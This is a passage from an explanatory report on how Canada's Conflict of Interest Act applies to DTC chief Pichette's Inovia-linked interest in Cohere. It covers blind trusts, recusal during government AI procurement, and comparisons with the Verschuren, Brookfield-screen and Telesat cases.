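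Pichette must put any controlled assets he does not sell into a trust, unless the Commissioner exempts him. The Commissioner can exempt office holders who are not ministers if their controlled assets pose no risk of a conflict, and the guidance suggests a limit of $60,000 on the assets' value. For declarable assets, a trust is voluntary unless the Commissioner orders him to give them up. His plan for a trust suggests that at least some of his Inovia interests are controlled, but he may only have wanted to avoid criticism.

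If his interests are controlled assets, the public summary statement must describe them, without giving their value, and say whether he sold them or put them in a trust. If they are declarable, he must declare them publicly by the same date. But a declaration may name only an Inovia fund, and readers would still have to find out whether that fund owns Cohere shares.

The ethics committee recommended extending section 17, which bans holding controlled assets, to assets held indirectly through companies, partnerships and trusts. Two earlier commissioners, Mary Dawson and Mario Dion, had proposed covering indirect holdings in 2013 and 2018. This change would make it harder to treat a fund differently from the assets it owns, but Parliament would still have to say whether shares in a private AI company count as controlled assets.

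### How does a blind trust work?

The owner transfers his assets to a trustee, who holds them in the trustee's name and decides whether to keep or sell them. Under section 27, the trustee must be independent of the owner, and the Commissioner has to be satisfied of this. The trustee can be a public trustee, a public company such as a trust company, or a professional who does this work.

The owner cannot give the trustee instructions or advice about managing the assets. The trust agreement may include general directions about risk, if the Commissioner approves them in advance, but it normally cannot require the trustee to invest in or avoid a particular industry. Pichette could not include an instruction to keep investing in AI.

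The trustee can periodically tell him the trust's total value and give him information he needs for legally required filings, but cannot tell him what the trust contains. He can still receive its income and add or withdraw money. The trustee returns whatever remains to him when he leaves office.

Setting up a trust for venture capital investments can be slow. Inovia would have to record the trustee as the new owner and might first have to consent to the transfer. This may explain some of the delay, though Pichette had been planning the trust since September.

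He could avoid these complications by selling, but under the 2011 guidance his relatives and friends cannot buy the assets. This might rule out some of his former partners at Inovia, who would otherwise be obvious buyers because they know what the funds are worth.

### The limits of a blind trust

Pichette would still know what he had put into a blind trust. Conacher told the ethics committee that "blind trusts are not blind at all", and he and Giorno both noted that the trusts' contents do not change often. Von Finckenstein acknowledged the problem in Prime Minister Carney's case. He said Carney knows which shares went into his trust and could profit from decisions that raise their value, although the trustee may have sold some of them.

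Pichette's trust would probably be less blind than Carney's, because venture fund stakes are hard to sell. If the trust consists mostly of Inovia investments, a sudden jump in its reported total value would suggest that one of the companies had done well, and he might be able to work out which one from news about Cohere.

He may also have promised an Inovia fund money that it has not yet collected. If the trustee had to ask him for cash to pay what he owed the fund, he would learn that the fund was still making investments or paying expenses.

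Thurlow defended blind trusts, saying that the owner no longer has legal control and that it is very difficult to tell office holders they cannot make decisions because of something outside their control. Stark argued that trusts and recusal let successful business people enter politics without suffering financially. For Pichette, the alternative might be a forced sale at a low price, which could put off other investors whose skills the government wants.

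But losing control of the assets does not remove the financial incentive, since they will still come back to him. It also changes less for Pichette than for someone with a portfolio of public shares, because as a former partner he already has no say in what Inovia buys or sells. The trust's main benefit is that it would stop him from using information from his government job to decide when to sell his interests. Recusal is needed to stop him from raising their value through DTC's decisions.

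The committee recommended that the prime minister sell all controlled assets within 60 days, but it did not propose this for agency heads. It also recommended that office holders, including Pichette, have to disclose the general categories of assets in their blind trusts, such as the industry. If Parliament adopted this, the public could learn that his trust held technology investments, though not necessarily Cohere shares.

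### What can the Commissioner do?

Before Pichette's arrangements become final, the Commissioner has to decide whether they are adequate and try to reach an agreement with him. Under section 30, the Commissioner can also order any measure needed to comply with the Act, including a sale or recusal. The Commissioner could therefore make Pichette give up an Inovia interest that the Act would normally let him keep.

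The public would also learn more from an order than from an informal agreement. If the Commissioner ordered Pichette to stay out of matters involving Cohere, Pichette's summary statement would have to describe those matters and how DTC would keep him out of them. Without an order, the Act requires a public declaration only after he recuses himself. The Commissioner could still make the details public, because he can choose to publish other documents in the registry.

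Any MP or senator with reasonable grounds to believe that Pichette broke the Act can ask the Commissioner to investigate. They must say which sections he may have broken and why they think so. The Commissioner must investigate unless the request is frivolous, vexatious or in bad faith, although he can stop later. The Commissioner can also start an investigation himself. He can compel witnesses to testify and produce documents, but does so in private.

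The Commissioner sends his report to the prime minister and publishes it. Nobody can change his conclusion about whether someone broke the Act, but it does not determine the punishment. Complying with the Act is a condition of Pichette's appointment, so the government could dismiss him for a serious breach.

The maximum fine under section 52 of the Act is $500, and it applies only to failures such as filing a report late or not declaring a recusal. Pichette would face no fine under the Act for deciding on a Cohere contract while in a conflict, or for keeping a controlled asset past the deadline, although he could be fined up to $500 for failing to send the Commissioner proof that he had sold the asset or put it in a trust.

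The financial penalty is no deterrent to someone who may have millions of dollars at stake. The risk to his job and reputation is much greater, especially since he works for $1 a year. Von Finckenstein has asked for higher fines, and the committee wants him to be able to penalize breaches of the main conflict rules and make office holders repay what they gained.

### What happens when he leaves?

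After leaving DTC, Pichette would still be barred from taking improper advantage of his former office, using its non-public information to advise clients or employers, or switching sides in a specific negotiation on which he had acted for or advised the government.

For one year after leaving office, he also could not work for, sign a service contract with or join the board of any organization with which he had "direct and significant official dealings" during his last year in office. Over the same period, he could not lobby any federal department with which he had such dealings, even without pay. The Commissioner can shorten or waive these restrictions on public-interest grounds. The Lobbying Act has separate rules.

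If Pichette keeps his promise to avoid Cohere's business, he should have no significant official dealings with the company, so the one-year ban would not stop him from rejoining its board the day after he leaves office. Until then, he would have to tell the Commissioner within seven days about any firm job offer, and section 10 forbids him from letting such an offer, or his own plans for outside work, influence his decisions.

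## Can recusal work when his agency buys AI for the whole government?

Recusal can keep Pichette out of decisions about a contract with Cohere. It works less well for decisions DTC makes before anyone names a supplier, such as whether to buy an AI tool, how much to spend and what security rules it must meet. These can be worth more to Cohere than any single contract. According to McIntyre, Pichette said that DTC's new chief operating officer would take the decisions involving Cohere. That leaves open how DTC will determine which decisions those are.

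### What does DTC have to spend?

The November 2026 budget put $1 billion over five years into a Government Transformation Fund, for technology projects that improve services or make public servants more productive. Pringle (2026) also reported in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* that the government is on track to cut the public service by 10% by 2029. With fewer people to do the work, departments will have a strong reason to automate some of it.

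The budget also pays for DTC's fellowship program for short-term experts. *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* (Osborne, 2026) gives the cost as $21.8 million, while Pringle gives $17.6 million over five years. The two figures may cover different things.

Nobody outside government knows what the fund will buy. Osborne, a researcher at the Canadian Shield Institute, wrote that it could pay for systems that Ottawa builds itself with Canadian providers or for more rented foreign services. Cohere is much more likely to benefit from the Canadian option.

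DTC's ordinary budget is much bigger than the fund. Shared Services Canada, now part of DTC, planned to spend $2.17 billion on federal IT operations in 2025–26 (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere's tech for its internal AI assistant*). The fund adds an average of $200 million a year, less than a tenth of that.

Shared Services had also been combining departments' purchases to get better prices, its chief financial officer, Scott Davis, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates (*Evidence*, 2026). This makes sense for taxpayers, but it also means a supplier can gain or lose customers in dozens of departments because of one decision at DTC.

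### Where does Ottawa already use Cohere's software?

Journalists have identified four federal uses.

| Where | Cohere's product | Price |
|---|---|---|
| ParlBrief, which summarizes parliamentary committee meetings | Command R+, a language model | Free trial during the 2025 pilot |
| CANChat, the government's in-house chatbot | Command A, a newer model | $339,000 for one year |
| The federal innovation department, ISED | North, for up to 1,400 users | Undisclosed |
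| The Communications Security Establishment | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

ISED built ParlBrief because its staff have three hours after each committee meeting to send senior officials a summary. OpenAI's Whisper transcribes the recordings, Cohere's model writes the summaries, and a model from the French company Mistral assesses the tone. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Federal departments test AI tool to help monitor what Parliament is doing* that ISED could easily replace any of these models and was paying nothing for Cohere's because its testing stayed within the free limit.

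Four departments took part in that pilot, which gave Cohere a chance to show them its product without a contract. A recusal triggered only by a contract or payment would therefore start too late.

The North deal in April 2026 was Cohere's first large federal deployment after it signed its memorandum of understanding with Ottawa. ISED wanted North for searching, drafting and automating routine work, and about a quarter of the department's 5,900 employees could get access. Sohail Manoussi, Cohere's head of Canadian public sector business, called the project "a technical blueprint" for modernizing the rest of the government (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department*). Manoussi has a commercial interest in saying so, but DTC could now make the project a model for other departments.

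Solomon and Lightbound signed the memorandum in August 2025. Mark Schaan, a senior industry department official, told MPs that such memoranda are a "signalling mechanism" that shows other departments a company's strategic value as they build their own systems, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #22 for Science and Research*.

The Conservative MP Tony Baldinelli dismissed this answer as "great government-speak", but it showed that officials who choose suppliers already know which companies ministers value. Coveo also has a memorandum, but a competitor without one starts at a disadvantage no matter who runs DTC.

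Shared Services also keeps a list of approved suppliers of AI productivity tools. The first group included IBM, Microsoft, OpenText, the Ottawa startup Copoly.ai and a partnership between Factr and Altis Technology. According to a memo obtained by The Logic, the department planned to reopen the list in spring 2026 so that others, including Cohere, could qualify. A place on the list does not guarantee orders, but a company without one may be unable to compete for them.

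### How does CANChat compare?

CANChat is the government's own version of ChatGPT, but it uses language models from several companies. Shared Services began developing it in 2023. About 11,500 employees in 20 departments had signed up by February 2026, and Davis told MPs in May that he expected every public servant to have access within a year.

Users pick a model from a menu. Shared Services recommended a modified version of Meta's Llama for professional correspondence, Google's Gemini for summaries and coding, and OpenAI's GPT-5 for research. It suggested Cohere's Command A for generating text and running agents, and noted that the model works in both official languages. Even this advice affects Cohere, because a bigger licence is easier to justify when more people choose its model.

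Ottawa controls CANChat and can change the models. With North, Cohere supplies the whole product and typically charges for each user, so the difference in cost could be very large if Ottawa bought North for everyone. At a hypothetical price of $30 per user per month, North would cost $504,000 a year for 1,400 users and $108 million for 300,000, which is more than half the Transformation Fund's average annual budget. Shared Services paid a flat $339,000 for Command A, though its spokesperson said the arrangement might grow as more people joined.

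That one-year licence began in November 2025, so DTC had to renew it, replace it or let it lapse at about the time of Pichette's hearing. This made it an early test of his recusal. The amount was tiny, but someone other than Pichette would have had to decide, even if the new chief operating officer had not yet started.

Security requirements could matter more than the licence. Davis told MPs that CANChat keeps data in Canada on government-approved infrastructure, where foreign service providers cannot reach it. Google and OpenAI normally run Gemini and GPT-5 on their own or their partners' computers. If DTC applied Davis's description strictly to every model on the menu, it might have to remove both or find another way to run them. Command A and Llama could stay, because Ottawa can run them itself. Such a rule would help Cohere even without naming the company, though DTC could have good security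 reasons for it.

### Five hypothetical cases

The most detailed public guide to the Act's exclusion for matters "of general application" is an assessment tool that officials wrote for Prime Minister Carney's conflict-of-interest screen. The screen keeps Carney away from files involving his former company, Brookfield. The Ethics Commissioner reviewed the tool, but it does not bind the Commissioner in Pichette's case.

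Officials gave the tool to the Commons ethics committee in November 2025. It works roughly like this:

1. If a listed company is dealing directly with the government, for example over a contract, the screen applies automatically.
2. If the decision affects an undetermined group of people or companies, it is of general application and the screen does not apply.
3. If it affects a broad class, the screen applies only when a listed company would benefit disproportionately.
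4. If it affects a small group, or a listed company would benefit disproportionately, the screen applies when there is a direct link between the prime minister's involvement and the company's interests.

The table applies these tests to five invented cases at DTC. It assumes that Pichette still has a financial interest in Cohere through Inovia.

| Hypothetical case | Does the recusal he described cover it? | Could the exclusion apply? |
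|---|---|---|
| DTC considers a contract with Cohere | Yes | No |
| Only Cohere's rivals bid for a contract | Not clearly | No, but the link to Cohere may be too remote |
| DTC writes a rule favouring Canadian language models | Not clearly | Possibly, depending on how officials define the group |
| DTC chooses between building a tool and buying one | Only if officials recognize Cohere as an option | Probably not |
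| DTC recruits a fellow from Cohere | The recruitment, but not the fellow's later work | No |

If DTC wanted to buy Cohere's North for the whole public service, Pichette would have to stay out, and the chief operating officer would negotiate the price and sign the contract. The difficulty is deciding when his recusal should start. Six months earlier, he might have set aside $100 million for "a government-wide AI assistant" without naming a supplier. If everyone at DTC expected Cohere to win, he would already have made the decision that mattered most to the company. His recusal should therefore start when Cohere becomes a realistic candidate.

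Pichette could face a conflict of interest even in a competition that Cohere doesn't enter. Suppose IBM and Microsoft bid to supply software that summarizes benefit applications. Choosing between them would probably affect Cohere too little to create a conflict. But canceling the competition because no Canadian company had entered, or shortening the contract from five years to one, could give Cohere another chance to compete, so Pichette should leave both decisions to someone else.

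DTC would also have to look beyond Cohere's name on the bids and check what other bidders are selling and who owns them. Cohere works with Oracle, Dell, Fujitsu and SAP, according to the Government of Canada, so another company's bid could include Cohere's model. Inovia might also own part of one of the bidders.

Officials could reasonably disagree about whether Pichette may write a rule favouring Canadian language models. One might clear him to write it because any company can develop a language model in Canada, so the rule affects an undetermined group. Another might say that the rule affects the few Canadian companies that already sell such models to large organizations, and that Cohere would gain far more than the rest.

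The assessment tool's example supports keeping Pichette out. Canada has two main mortgage insurers, and Carney's screen covers one of them, Sagen. The clerk of the Privy Council, who heads the public service, decided that two companies were too few to be a broad class, so mortgage insurance matters trigger the screen. Cohere's position among Canadian language model developers is at least as strong as Sagen's among mortgage insurers. However, the tool does not give a minimum number of companies for a broad class.

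**Building or buying.** Pichette's briefing note may list only two choices, an in-house tool or a commercial one, and leave the supplier for later. This decision is about one project, not a general policy, so the exclusion probably would not help him. But he could not tell from the note that the decision was about Cohere.

In practice, DTC's staff would have a good idea of who might get the work. The Logic reported that ISED tested North alongside a competing platform it had developed itself. An in-house tool could also use Cohere's model, as CANChat and ParlBrief do, so Cohere might earn something either way. But it would usually earn much more from a purchase of North, so Pichette should not decide whether to build or buy any tool that North could replace.

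**A fellow from Cohere.** Temporary recruits often remain employees of their companies, as DTC's new technology chief will at Wealthsimple. DTC would probably need an agreement with Cohere to borrow one of its employees, and Pichette's recusal should cover that agreement. He could still set the fellowship's general rules.

The greater risk comes after the fellow arrives. A Cohere engineer who helped DTC write the requirements for an AI assistant could favour features that Cohere already offers, perhaps without meaning to, and might see competitors' prices. Pichette's recusal would not prevent this, because the conflict would be the fellow's. DTC would need to keep the fellow away from purchases that Cohere might bid for, even though an AI engineer might be most useful on those projects.

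Publishing fellows' employers would also help. In November 2026 the Conservatives attacked another new agency, the Major Projects Office, over private-sector staff on loan to it. Ministers replied that such exchanges had existed for decades. Smith was sceptical of the accusations but said the government's lack of disclosure had made them easier to spread.

### Can the chief operating officer decide freely?

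A chief operating officer normally reports to the chief executive, who assesses the officer's work and controls the budget. DTC's officer will know from Pichette's 2025 submission how highly he thinks of Cohere, and could feel some pressure even if Pichette said nothing. The officer might also reject a good offer from Cohere to avoid looking obedient.

Ordinary management also makes recusal difficult in practice. If a Cohere project needed more money or staff, the officer might have to take them from projects that Pichette runs. Pichette would then either learn about the Cohere project or have to give up some control over DTC's budget.

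The government could send these decisions to someone who does not depend on him:

- **Lightbound, the minister.** He is Pichette's boss, so he has no reason to fear him. But he signed the Cohere memorandum, and people would suspect politics if a minister chose the supplier himself.
- **A deputy minister in another department.** This would give the most independence from Pichette. It would also be slower, and the deputy would probably need technical advice from DTC's staff.
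- **The chief operating officer, reporting to someone else on these files.** The officer could take Cohere files to Lightbound's deputy minister, who would also assess that part of the officer's work. DTC would keep its expertise, though Pichette would still be the officer's boss for everything else.

The last option seems the most practical, if DTC also widens the recusal from one company to one kind of product. Pichette could hand over all large purchases of language models and the rules that govern them. Staff would no longer have to guess whether a file might eventually help Cohere, and he would still run federal websites, sign-in systems and networks. The government would lose his judgment on a subject it hired him to work on, but it would lose more by not hiring him.

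Excluding everyone with industry ties would be worse. The Office of the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner says its job is both to manage conflicts and to help qualified people move in and out of public service. Someone who has run technology companies may know when a supplier is charging too much or promising something it cannot deliver. DTC spends billions of dollars on technology, so it needs some of that experience. This is a reason to hire people like Pichette, but it does not require his subordinate to decide on Cohere.

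### What happened at Sustainable Development Technology Canada?

Annette Verschuren's case shows how a recusal can fail even when the written rules are good. In June 2019 the government appointed her to chair Sustainable Development Technology Canada (SDTC), a federal foundation that funded clean technology companies. She stayed on the boards of the Verschuren Centre and MaRS, two organizations that helped such companies grow. She also remained chief executive and majority owner of NRStor, an energy storage company.

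SDTC had a sensible procedure for conflicts. Several weeks before a meeting, staff sent directors a list of the companies seeking money. The directors declared their conflicts and then received detailed information only about projects where they had none. Any director with a conflict was supposed to leave the room while the board discussed and voted on that project.

Verschuren abstained from board votes on companies with ties to the Verschuren Centre or MaRS, but did not leave the meetings. The Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner concluded in the *Verschuren Report* that this broke the Conflict of Interest Act's rules on decisions and recusal. A director has to leave the room, or move to a separate waiting room in an online meeting, so that "their mere presence cannot influence the decision of others".

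She also took part in decisions in March 2020 and March 2021 to give COVID-19 relief payments to companies that SDTC already funded, including NRStor. The Commissioner found that she broke the same two rules by doing so. He did not find that she had improperly tried to influence her colleagues, although she had proposed the motions. The payments were not her idea, and she did not help set the eligibility rules or the amounts.

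The Commissioner partly blamed the board's practice of sometimes approving funding for many companies together, which meant a director could not leave for just one of them. DTC could repeat this mistake with the Transformation Fund. If officials gave Pichette a package of 20 projects and one used Cohere's software, approving the package would involve him in a decision on Cohere. Officials would have to separate that project first.

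Leah Lawrence, SDTC's former chief executive, described a wider change in behaviour. She told MPs that one director had stepped back from an organization because of a possible conflict. About a year after Verschuren's appointment, she said, the director told her that "direct conflicts are now allowed" and that he would join the organization's board. SDTC had funded the organization, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #107 for Industry, Science and Technology*. This is Lawrence's account of a private conversation, but directors plausibly followed what they thought the chair would accept. DTC's staff and fellows are likely to watch Pichette for similar signals.

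Verschuren resigned in November 2023. CTV News' *Ethics commissioner flags conflict at Sustainable Development and Technology Canada* reported that the government abolished SDTC in June 2024, after the auditor general criticized its handling of public money. The Commissioner published his findings in July 2024.

Her conflicts were more direct than Pichette's. She ran and mostly owned a company that received federal money while she chaired the foundation that paid it. Pichette has left Cohere's board, and nobody has reported that he took part in a federal decision about the company. But both led federal bodies that could help young technology companies in which they had interests.

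Recusal would also be less effective at DTC than it would have been at SDTC, because the chief operating officer will still work for Pichette after he leaves the meeting. Verschuren's colleagues were fellow directors who had their own votes and did not work for her. The finding on influence also suggests that silent pressure on a subordinate would be very hard to prove.

### How does Carney's Brookfield screen work?

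Carney and the Commissioner agreed on his conflict-of-interest screen in July 2025. It covers Brookfield, the payments company Stripe, and the companies Carney knew they owned or controlled when he set up his blind trust. A published annex lists them.

Departments look for files that might involve these companies. Officials at the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, then study each file and make a recommendation. The clerk of the Privy Council decides whether the screen applies, and the prime minister's chief of staff has to agree. Until they decide, officials treat the file as if the screen applies.

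If the screen applies, officials mark the documents "not to be shown to the PM" and send the decision to another minister, Dominic LeBlanc. Carney must not learn about the file until the decision is final and public.

The clerk, Michael Sabia, told MPs in November 2025 that he and the chief of staff had ruled on 13 cases and that the screen applied in six. Of the other seven, five did not involve direct dealings with the companies and two were general tax measures. Sabia said the Commissioner had approved every ruling. Four of the six screened files were still secret at the time, so MPs could not judge those rulings themselves.

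Critics pointed out that Sabia and the chief of staff both serve at the prime minister's pleasure, which gives them a reason to avoid displeasing him. DTC's chief operating officer may be in a similar position. But in Carney's case, several people examine each file and have to write down their reasons, and the Commissioner can review the result. It is not clear from Pichette's public statements that DTC has any of these protections.

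DTC could copy much of this system. Someone outside Pichette's office could keep a list of Inovia's companies and check new projects against it before he saw them. This would also help once he has a blind trust, because he could not ask the trustee what he owns. The list should include every company Inovia's funds owned when he left, since he could not know which ones the trustee or the firm had sold.

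The main difference would be the workload. Thirteen cases in about four months is manageable for the Privy Council Office, and most of a prime minister's work has nothing to do with Brookfield. DTC exists to buy and run technology, so a much larger share of Pichette's files could affect Cohere or another Inovia company. If his staff screened every doubtful file, they might have to withhold much of the agency's AI work from its chief executive.

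### What does the Telesat dispute add?

The dispute over Telesat, a satellite company outside the Brookfield screen, began in early November 2026. The Conservatives asked the Commissioner to investigate Carney's ties to the company. His friend Dan Goldberg runs it, and Ottawa had given it a $2.3 billion Arctic defence contract. John Brassard, the Conservative chair of the Commons ethics committee, called it part of a pattern of "self-dealing", according to Legree (2026), in *Q&A*. He also wanted Carney to give up his investments before the government awarded more contracts.

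Ministers defended Telesat as important to Canadian sovereignty and said the government already had a rigorous ethics system. Smith thought the accusations were mostly innuendo, but said ministers could have repeated Carney's explanation instead of just praising the company.

These are allegations, and there is no reported finding that Carney broke the rules. But the case shows the limits of a screen based on a list. Officials could apply the Brookfield screen perfectly and still let a Telesat file reach Carney, because his link to the company was a friendship. He asked for a screen covering Goldberg only after the contract had become a political problem.

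Friendships could also put Pichette in a conflict. After his years at Inovia and on several boards, he probably has friends at companies that will sell to DTC. If Inovia never owned a friend's company, nobody at DTC will know to intercept its files unless he tells them.
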